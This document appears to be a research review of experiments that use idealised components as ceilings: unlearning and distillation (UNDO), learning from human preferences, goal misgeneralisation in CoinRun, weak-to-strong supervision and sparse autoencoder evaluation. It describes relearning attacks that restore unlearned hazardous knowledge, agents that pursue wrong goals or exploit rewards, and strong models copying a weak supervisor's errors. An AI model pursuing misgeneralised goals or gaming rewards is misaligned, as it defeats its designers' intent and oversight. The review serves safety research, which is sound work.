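The second student is useless as a practical method, because anyone who had a clean model to copy would use that model instead. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the clean model with the original model after unlearning by an ordinary method such as MaxEnt, and trained a randomly initialised network to copy it. They call this Unlearn-and-Distill, since *distillation* is the usual name for training one model on another's outputs.

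The actual unlearned models were good enough training targets in most cases. With each of three unlearning methods, in both settings, the distilled model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model, and in some cases it came close to the clean model.

The weakest result came from a third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), in the arithmetic setting. RMU scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes material from the forget set. The RMU model scored 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt model. Lee and colleagues think this poor trade-off explains why the RMU student did worse.

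A teacher can also pass on a capability without displaying it. In a small side experiment, the same team made a model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a fresh model, which was still vulnerable to relearning. Stories with trees closely resemble stories without them, whereas Korean is very different from English. Dangerous biology is probably more like the tree case, because it overlaps with ordinary biology that developers want the model to keep.

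Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training the model from scratch. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues damage the old weights instead of discarding them, in a method called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). After ordinary unlearning, they replace the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to give up. At α = 0 the old weights are intact, and at α = β = 1 they are entirely random. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it recovers 95% of its performance on the retain set, or until it has gone once through the training data.

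Lee and colleagues measure how well this works on a scale from 0, the unlearned model (the baseline), to 1, the clean model (the ceiling). Each model's score is the share of that gap that UNDO closes. In the language setting, this share rises roughly in line with the amount of compute used. In arithmetic, damage makes a meaningful difference only once α reaches about 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a clean model with 60–80% of the compute needed to train one. The saving in labels matters more than this modest saving in compute. To train a clean model, someone has to go through all the training data and find everything unwanted, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

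The gains were smaller on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, using a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the model harder to retrain but lowered its general knowledge, and the overall trade-off was about the same as for other methods. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25. Stronger damage, at α = 0.6, lowered it to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

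Lee and colleagues blame too little retraining, since they had only enough computing power to retrain on 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. This is plausible, because in the smaller settings a model with α = 0.6 needed 20–35% of its original data to recover. But it remains a guess until someone with more computing power tests it. Also, no version of Gemma-2-2B has been trained without any hazardous biology, so nobody can measure how far UNDO falls short of the ceiling on this benchmark.

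### Matching in image classifiers

Georgiev and colleagues had tried the same oracle component a year earlier and judged it much more favourably. They wanted to make an image classifier behave as if certain pictures had never been in its training data. Their method, which they call oracle matching, fine-tunes the trained classifier to copy a clean model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

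The outputs of 100 unlearned classifiers were very close to those of 100 clean ones, picture by picture, including on pictures that neither group had trained on. This result was uncertain at first, even with perfect outputs to train on, because the classifier might have copied the clean model only on the pictures used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation needed to train a clean model, whereas retraining from scratch had to run for more than 60% of its full length to do as well on the forget set.

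With the ceiling established, only the unavailable part remained. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the clean model's outputs with estimates:

estimated clean output = current output − Σ β<sub>i</sub>

Each β<sub>i</sub> is the estimated effect of one forgotten picture on the classifier's output for the picture in question, and the sum runs over the forget set. To estimate these effects, the researchers trained thousands of classifiers on random parts of the data and recorded how the outputs changed. Fine-tuning on the estimates worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the true outputs. The researchers don't count this extra training in the computation needed for each unlearning request, because the same estimates serve for many later requests. A method that estimates the effects with a thousandth of the computation gave worse results, though still better than those of earlier unlearning methods.

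By this measure, the problem with earlier unlearning methods was an implementation failure. They didn't train the model toward the right outputs, and supplying even approximate versions of those outputs fixed the problem.

### Whether the two results conflict

Georgiev and colleagues judged success by outputs, while Lee and colleagues judged it by relearning. Lee's first student passed the output test, since its outputs were almost identical to the clean model's before the attack began, but it failed the relearning test. The language results are therefore consistent with the image results, but the language experiment also included a harder test.

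Georgiev and colleagues start from a definition of unlearning that is stricter than the test they ran. For any set of possible models, unlearning must be about as likely as clean training to produce a model in that set. The definition applies to the weights themselves, and a relearning attack starts from the weights, so a method that met the definition would also produce models that relearn like clean ones. Comparing distributions over millions of weights is impractical, so researchers instead test consequences of the definition, such as similar outputs and slow relearning.

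Georgiev and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the two tests would give the same result. For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, they prove that matching the clean model's outputs moves the old weights all the way to the clean model's weights. The two models are then identical, so no attack could tell them apart. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. Georgiev and colleagues take the speed of oracle matching as a sign that a network with nearly clean outputs exists close to the original weights. If Lee's explanation is right, the closeness that makes the method fast also makes the capability easy to bring back.

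The right test depends on who might attack the model. If a company keeps its classifier's weights private and only needs it to behave as though it had never seen certain photographs, matching outputs may be enough. But Georgiev and colleagues mention sharing a model for others to fine-tune as one reason to change its weights at all, and Lee's result suggests that matching outputs may not be enough in that case.

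The gap between the two tests appears in image classifiers as well as language models. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), some of the methods that did well on the ordinary performance measure were more vulnerable to relearning.

### Work in 2026

New methods still use the same design as Lee's first student. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a language model's outputs away from the forget set. It then fine-tunes the original model to copy the steered outputs, which avoids running three models at once. Because the copy starts from the old weights, Lee's experiment suggests that it would relearn quickly even if the steered outputs were perfect.

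A model that perfectly copies one clean model also copies some effects of chance in that model's training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment in which each model learns some facts to keep and others to forget, while a clean reference model gets the same training without the facts to forget. The paper does not call this reference an exact oracle, because rebuilding it from fresh random draws gave noticeably different results. The shift in a single fact's score reached 0.93 nats (a unit of prediction error) at the 90th percentile, compared with the reference's average error of 2.4 nats on the facts it kept.

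They also found that scoring a model by how closely its outputs match the reference's can reward it for knowledge it still has. This separately supports Lee's result, because it means a good match is weak evidence of forgetting even before anyone attacks the model.

Their experiment covers 45 combinations of model and random seed, using only small and medium-sized models. They leave larger models to future work because every combination needs its own reference. Lee's comparison is also hard to scale because it requires training the original model, the clean model and the randomly initialised student. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a version of it on a large language model.

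## Training with true rewards and true labels

Unlearning needs ideal outputs to copy, but most alignment training depends on judgements. A person or a model has to decide which of two behaviours is better, or whether an answer is correct. Some of these judgements are wrong, which is an obvious possible cause of poor training results. In games and benchmark tasks, researchers know the correct judgements and can use those instead.

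### Human comparisons and the true reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this test while scaling human feedback up to deep neural networks. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. A person chooses the better of two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and if the totals for the two clips are R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

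exp(R<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(R<sub>1</sub>) + exp(R<sub>2</sub>)]

The person keeps comparing new clips while the agent trains on this learned reward.

Every task also had a true reward function, such as the points in a game, which these agents could not see. Christiano and colleagues used it to build two idealised versions of the method.

| What the agent learned from | Ideal parts | Term |
|---|---|---|
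| Human comparisons | None | Baseline |
| Synthetic comparisons, computed from the true reward | The human judge | Ceiling for the judge |
| The true reward itself | The judge and the reward model | Joint ceiling |

They also had to keep the tasks from revealing the true reward. An Atari game shows the score on the screen, so they blacked it out. A robotics task normally ends when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling matters, so they let the episodes continue and added a penalty for falling to the true reward. They also removed the true reward's penalty for large torques in the robot's joints, because nobody can see torque in a video clip.

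On the robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human comparisons were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, so the judges' mistakes did little harm on these tasks.

The Atari results varied more. With synthetic comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they got close but took longer, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached that level. The synthetic labels were all correct, so the shortfall on the last two games came from the reward model or from having too few comparisons to train it.

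On Atari, agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are hard to judge.

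### Where the learned reward won

Robotics agents trained with a reward model learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons earned slightly more true reward than agents trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. A shaped reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. The reward model assigned positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards.

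People's comparisons can also shape a reward. In the Ant task, contractors had instructions to prefer the robot that was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The agent trained on their comparisons did much better than the agents trained on synthetic ones. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that tries random actions rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any true reward. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing. An agent trained on these preferences beat one trained on the true reward with the same type of algorithm. But it only matched DQN, a different algorithm also trained on the true reward, so that reward may have been good enough for a learner that could use it better.

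The evidence for these human wins is weak because each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five. Christiano and colleagues did not test their explanations for the wins. For the Ant task, they could have programmed the synthetic judge to put standing upright first. If its comparisons had then worked as well as the human ones, the instruction would explain the difference.

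The true reward defines success, but it isn't necessarily the best reward to train on. Training on it gives a useful reference score, but not a guaranteed upper limit. For related reasons, a very accurate reward model can be a poor training signal.

More exact information can also make a worse training signal. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model each clip's total true reward instead of a label for which clip was better. The totals contain more information, since a comparison can be computed from them. But they worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

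### Adding one kind of error at a time

Human judges differ from a perfect judge in several ways at once. Christiano and colleagues list labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons for the weaker Atari results, but their experiment could not separate the effects of these factors.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies such flaws separately. It starts with a simulated teacher that always prefers the clip with more true reward, then changes one thing about the teacher.

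| Teacher | Difference from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with better odds for the better clip when the difference is large |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the pair a tie if the rewards are close |

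The random and short-sighted teachers both use a modified version of the earlier formula. The total for a clip of H steps becomes

β Σ γ<sup>H−t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>

where r<sub>t</sub> is the true reward at step t. The number β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and γ sets how quickly earlier steps lose weight. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the teacher is right about 95% of the time when the totals differ by 3, but only about 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a step that comes ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one.

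The team tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. They generally scored an agent by dividing the true reward it earned by the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on that reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from the teacher worked just as well. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never give a wrong answer, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc.

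One of these scores alone is little evidence of whether a method could work with people. Suppose two methods both score 0.9 with a perfect teacher, but when 10% of the answers are wrong, one still scores 0.85 and the other drops to 0.4. Only the first is promising. Adding errors gradually, like making the partial corrections that Nushi and colleagues suggest, shows how good the real part has to be. Adding them by type shows which errors are worth preventing. If people's short-sightedness does harm but their slips don't, longer clips or better instructions may help more than double-checking every answer.

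On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, agents learned more from the Skip and Equal teachers than from Oracle, the perfect teacher. This is likely because Oracle has to choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. Its choice is correct but doesn't show how small the difference is, whereas an answer of "tie" does. An oracle component can therefore be free of errors and still leave out information that a real person would provide.

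*B-Pref* covers only part of the range between a perfect teacher and a person. It tests one error rate for mistakes and one setting for randomness, and it never combines two flaws, although its code allows this. Its teachers also make mistakes at random, while people tend to repeat the same ones. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses teachers from the same family. Its Equal teacher becomes less discriminating as the agent improves, so it can treat a difference as clear early in training and as a tie later.

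### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Correct labels can still fail to cover situations that matter. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the synthetic comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The comparisons were all correct, but they covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent. On Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing points is bad without learning that scoring points is good, so the agent played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

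This kind of problem can occur even when the agent trains on the true reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

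The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there. A wrong reward can't be the cause, because the reward was exactly what they wanted in every training level. The test score supports this conclusion too, because the CoinRun agent earned little of the reward it had trained on. An agent that exploits a badly written reward, by contrast, earns a lot of it while doing something its designers dislike.

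The experiment does not show which other part is to blame. One candidate is the set of training levels. In all of them, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the end would have earned exactly the same points. Checking the rewards more carefully would not have helped, because there was no error to find. (Even perfect data can leave several possible rewards equally well supported.)

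Langosco and colleagues tested this by changing the levels while keeping the reward the same. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often, and raising that share helped further. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but not in a way that separated the two goals.

The original result is therefore a concept failure if the training levels count as fixed, and an implementation failure if developers can improve them.

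It is hard to know in advance how much variety a task needs. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

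The learning algorithm is another possible cause of the failure. It has two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall passable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate peaked just before it, so an agent following the critic should have stayed there. But the actor had learned to move right, and it walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

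Replacing the critic with a perfect one would probably not help if the training levels stayed the same, because a perfect critic's estimates would also rise as the agent moves right. To help, the perfect critic would have to be used on levels where the coin and the end are apart, and then the new levels would be providing the missing information.

More experience may help even without more rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels, without receiving reward information there, pursued the coin.

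Sometimes the reward does not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards fit both "reach lines" and "reach yellow things", so this choice is a mistake only if the designers meant the first.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

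In these experiments, people could have judged every clip correctly with enough care. Future AI systems may do work that people can't judge reliably at all, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by having a small language model supervise a much larger one. Their procedure has three steps:

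1. Train a weak model on true labels and have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. Train a strong model, the *student*, on those flawed labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels.

The student's score is the baseline B, and the score of the copy trained on true labels is the ceiling C. The third score is W, the weak model's own. Burns and colleagues combine them in a measure called the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

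PGR = (B − W) / (C − W)

A student has a PGR of 0 if it does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. In the image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on true labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 41.5%.

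The same experiment shows why it is risky to compare PGRs between models. A second, less capable student was less accurate than the first, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, about 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three types of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers |
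| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to over 40% when the two models are close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

On the language benchmarks, the researchers trained the student on a mix of each weak label and the student's current answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method worked less well when the supervisor and student were close in size.

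The third task is the closest to actual alignment training, and it gave the worst results. The strong model learned much more from the true labels than from the weak ones, so the weak labels caused most of the gap. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. However, the "true" labels in this task are human preferences, the same kind of fallible judgement that Christiano and colleagues replaced with the true reward, so this ceiling doesn't show what perfect supervision would achieve.

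### What the student learns from wrong labels

Burns and colleagues also used true labels for smaller parts of the method, such as deciding when to stop training. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. On the ChatGPT task, it added about 5 points. They call this "cheating" because nobody could do it in practice, but as an oracle component it shows that students often learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later.

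Theoretical work has since supported this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels.

In another test, the researchers kept the student's internal activity and replaced only the last step, the simple classifier that turns this activity into an answer. A new classifier trained on true labels was right 72% of the time on the original strong model, and 78% if the model had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though the model's own answers were worse. On these tasks, much of the shortfall therefore comes from how the model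 turns what it has learned into an answer.

The type of error mattered as well as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them, and it often became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors followed a simple pattern, such as always mislabelling the longest questions, the student quickly learned it.

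The most extreme version added the weak model's opinion to the end of each question, which made copying it trivial. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the method that encourages students to trust their own answers. This is a reason for caution about *B-Pref*'s Mistake teacher, because random mistakes at a rate of 10% already did harm there, and predictable ones at the same rate could do more.

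The main results also warrant caution. The students in these experiments were surprisingly bad at copying the weak model's mistakes, and the largest students copied the fewest. A superhuman model that has read a great deal of human writing, however, may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

### Whether the ceiling is fair

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as roughly everything the strong model knows about a task. That holds only if training on true labels brings out all of this knowledge, and a better training method might bring out more. Researchers who improve the student's training therefore need to improve the ceiling's training in the same way. Suppose W is 60, B is 62 and C is 80, which gives a PGR of 10%. If an extra training step adds 3 points to both B and C, the PGR is 25% with the old ceiling but about 22% with the new one. Burns and colleagues made this adjustment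 for the extra training on ChatGPT answers, and the PGR still rose by about 10–20 points.

Pretraining may also have made the student's knowledge unusually easy to bring out, because GPT-4's training data probably included questions much like those in the benchmarks, along with people's answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model would have no superhuman answers in its training data. The image experiment avoids this problem because its strong models were pretrained without labels, and the students still recovered about half the gap.

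A model can have a high PGR and still perform poorly. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used a set of 500 mathematics problems on which one weak model solved 11.4% and the corresponding ceiling was 19.6%. A student with a PGR of 100% would still get about four out of five problems wrong. Whether that counts as success depends on the target accuracy, which PGR does not take into account.

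The measure is also unstable because only 8.2 points separate the weak model from the ceiling. A single problem changes the PGR by more than 2 points. A student that solved 15.5% of the problems would have a PGR of 50%, but sampling error could easily make it 30% or 70%. The researchers recognised this risk and repeated the test on about 5,000 problems. The gap grew to 10.8 points, and they judged the results consistent with those of the smaller test.

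PGR also doesn't show whether the weak model was needed. Someone had to provide true labels to train it, and the strong model could have learned from those labels directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds an *outperforming ratio*, which is the error of a strong model trained on the limited true labels divided by the error of the student. Both errors are measured relative to the best possible predictor. Suppose the weak model's error is 30, the student's is 20 and the ceiling's is 10, so the PGR is 50%. If direct training on the true labels gives an error of 15, the ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means developers would do better to train the strong model directly on the true labels.

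The original language experiments would probably look bad by this standard. Their weak model learned from true labels for half of each dataset, and a strong model trained on those same labels would presumably score close to the ceiling. This matters for anyone who wants to use the method with today's models, but it doesn't undermine the experiments, because the weak model stands in for people, whose judgement developers can't replace with better labels.

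### Labels from one domain, tests in another

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the ceiling as the most a student can achieve from weak labels alone. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but students can exceed it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which tests reward models, students trained with a method called ANCHOR beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on the type of data they had trained on. The margin is tiny and may be due to chance.

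The same paper makes better use of the ceiling by testing reward models on a new domain, meaning a different dataset of preferences. It compares each student with two strong models trained on true labels, one from the old domain and one from the new. The difference between those two models measures the accuracy lost by moving to the new domain, even with correct labels. The difference between the student and the model trained on true labels from the old domain measures the additional accuracy lost by using weak labels.

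| Training method | Loss from changing domain | Loss from weak labels | Total gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence-based training | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

With plain training, replacing every weak label with a true one would recover only 1.15 of the 6.37 missing points. The other 5.22 points are lost because the reward model is used in a domain where it was not trained, so a test confined to the original domain would have missed them. As in the CoinRun result, correct supervision in one set of situations did not produce correct behaviour in another.

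All these measurements require true labels, which nobody will have for tasks that people can't judge. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a partial substitute that needs no labels. It compares the internal activity of the weak and strong models to estimate how much the strong model can represent that the weak model can't. In one experiment, 28 smaller language models each supervised the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the estimate correlated strongly with how well the larger model performed. The estimate could help developers choose between possible supervisors, but checking the correlation still required tasks with known answers.

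## Interpretability with labelled features

In the experiments on rewards and weak supervision, researchers replaced fallible judgements with true ones. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, using methods that break its internal activity into features. These features are harder to idealise because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. For a narrow task, however, researchers can label the inputs and use the labels to build a set of features that serves as an oracle component.

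### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Each layer of a language model produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Many researchers think an activation is roughly the sum of a few features, each a fixed direction (also a list of numbers) that represents something like "this text is about baseball". A model can have many more features than an activation has numbers, because only a few are active at once.

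A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for these features without using labels. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list of feature strengths f<sub>i</sub>, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds them up to get a reconstruction, â. Training typically minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. The formula doesn't measure whether the features mean anything to people, but researchers hope that a sparse, accurate description of the activations will also be understandable.

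Auditors use SAEs to look for hidden behaviour. Other researchers use them for *steering*, which means changing a feature's activity while the model runs to change its output. For example, turning up a feature for hair should make the model write about hair.

SAEs have often done worse at such tasks than simpler methods. One possible reason is that the model has no usable features for the concept, in which case the idea of controlling it through features has failed. Another is that the features exist but SAE training didn't find them. A third is that the SAE found them but researchers are choosing the wrong ones from many thousands. Replacing the SAE's features with labelled ones tests whether usable features exist. Keeping the SAE and using labels to choose among its features tests how much of the problem comes from choosing the wrong ones.

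### A dictionary built from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built labelled features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified which of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, perform this task.

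Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first. For every value v of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed

u<sub>v</sub> = average activation over sentences with v − average activation over all sentences

They did this separately for each relevant place in the model. The features for one attention head form a *feature dictionary*. They reconstructed an activation by adding three features, one for each attribute, to the overall average. To change Mary to Anna in the model's activations, they subtracted the Mary feature and added the Anna feature.

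They then ran three tests, which work for labelled dictionaries and SAEs alike:

1. *Reconstruction.* Replace the activations with their reconstructions and see whether the model can still do the task. Then remove the reconstructions from the activations and see whether it loses the ability.
2. *Control.* Change an attribute by adding and removing a few features. Compare the model's next word with the one it produces when given the whole activation from a sentence that really has the new attribute.
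3. *Interpretability.* Check whether each feature is active on sentences that share a recognisable property, and whether it affects the output accordingly.

The labelled dictionary approximated activations well with as few as three active features. Swapping one feature for another gave the right next word more than 80% of the time at every group of heads tested. The figures for the repeated name are less informative, because the model's answer was often right without any edit. The dictionary also passed the third test, but only because its features are the labels, so its perfect score is uninformative, like the last figure on Ng's face-recognition slide. The first two tests are informative because the rest of GPT-2 Small has to run on the altered activations.

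Usable features therefore exist for this task, so their absence can't explain a poor SAE result. Because the labels come from the sentence, they could have leaked information that the activation does not contain. Makelov and colleagues prove that this matters little with enough data, since an attribute's averaged features shrink to zero if a linear method can't read the attribute from the activations. The ceiling is still slightly too high, because the labels identify the three active features with certainty, whereas an SAE has to infer them from the activation.

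### How far the SAEs fell short

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on activations from the name-completion sentences and another on activations from ordinary web text.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Good | Over 80% correct after swapping one feature |
| SAEs trained on the task | Clearly worse, but usable | With up to six features changed, worked for word order and slightly for the name that appears once |
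| SAEs trained on web text | Worse again | Often needed 32 or more features for a measurable effect |

Poor feature selection explains little of the gap in control. For each sentence, a search procedure with access to the target activation picked which SAE features to change. No real user would have that activation, so the selection was close to ideal, while the features themselves were not idealized. The selection was not fully ideal because the procedure chose features one at a time and tried to match the target activation rather than get the model to predict the right next word.

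As a baseline, some SAEs were given random directions as features and learned only when to activate them. They did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. This means the web-text features gave little useful control here. It doesn't show that they are meaningless, because the SAEs with random features had the advantage of training on the task.

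The interpretability results were better. Both kinds of SAE had many features that matched names, positions or combinations of the two. Keeping only the recognisable features often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often eliminated much of it. An SAE can therefore show what a component represents even if it is a poor tool for changing that representation.

The labelled dictionary also helped explain why the SAEs missed some features. In one attention head, the two names affect the output about equally, but the features for the name that appears once are slightly larger. The SAEs found many features for that name and few for the repeated name, whatever settings the researchers tried. They then used the labelled dictionary to shrink the larger features in the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they shrank those features, the more features the SAEs found for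 the repeated name.

Word order has only two possible values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations drawn from two random clusters. For any λ, and even with unlimited data, an SAE with one feature per cluster had a higher training loss than a suitably randomised SAE with many features. More data would therefore not have produced the obvious features, at least in that artificial setting. Some of the shortfall in GPT-2 Small may be easier to fix, since the researchers did not tune their SAEs thoroughly.

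### Whether people chose the right attributes

The main objection to this ceiling is that people chose the attributes. GPT-2 Small may represent the sentence with different ones, and an SAE that found those would then look worse than it is. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They have two partial answers. First, they tried other sets of attributes, and none did better. One richer set produced approximately the same features. Second, their control test ignores what the SAE features mean, and it can change different features in different sentences. An SAE loses points on this test only if it needs many features, or large changes, to alter something that people want to alter.

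These answers work better for control than for understanding. Someone who wants to change a name needs features that can change names, whatever other features the model has. But several dictionaries might reconstruct the activations equally well, so the labelled one's success doesn't prove that it matches the model's own concepts.

The labelled dictionary's task is also easier, because it covers only three attributes of a fixed type of sentence, while an SAE trained on web text has to cover everything. Good features for one task don't guarantee that a single dictionary could serve all tasks equally well. The SAEs trained on the task are a fairer comparison, and they also did worse than the labelled dictionary.

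In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to tasks whose mechanism nobody had mapped by hand. They used an automatic procedure to find the attention heads that carry each attribute, then built labelled features at those heads. They tested GPT-2 Small, the smaller Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B on a task in which the model continues a repeated pattern of names. In all three models, the labelled dictionaries scored above 0.9 out of 1 on reconstruction, and over 80% of edits made with them succeeded.

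The SAEs again did worse. On Gemma-2-2B, changing 16 features produced the right answer in 40–50% of cases. Changing only two produced it in 25% of cases with an SAE of 65,000 features, and in about 5% with one of 16,000. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the SAEs, because they were trained on the model's main stream of activity, which combines the outputs of many heads, but tested on the outputs of single heads.

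### Board games with a known state

Language models that play board games offer many more labels, because a program can compute the true position after any move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied one model trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Both models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had found that they represent the board internally.

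The researchers listed every possible fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128. They then scored the SAE features from 0 to 1 on two measures. *Coverage* is how well the best single feature for each fact detects it, averaged over all the facts. *Reconstruction* is how well the whole board can be recovered from all the features that are highly reliable when active.

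| Features | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with labels to read one fact from the activations, so the probes' scores serve as a ceiling. The random model's scores serve as a floor. In chess, the SAE closes 87% of the gap between floor and ceiling on reconstruction but only 43% on coverage. In Othello, it closes 96% on reconstruction and 35% on coverage.

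Most of the information about the board therefore survives in the SAE, but seldom as one feature per fact. For example, a feature may be active only when the knight on f3 is part of a common arrangement of pieces. Several such features together can show where the knight is, although none detects it every time. The best feature for each fact was chosen using the labels, so poor selection can't explain the low coverage.

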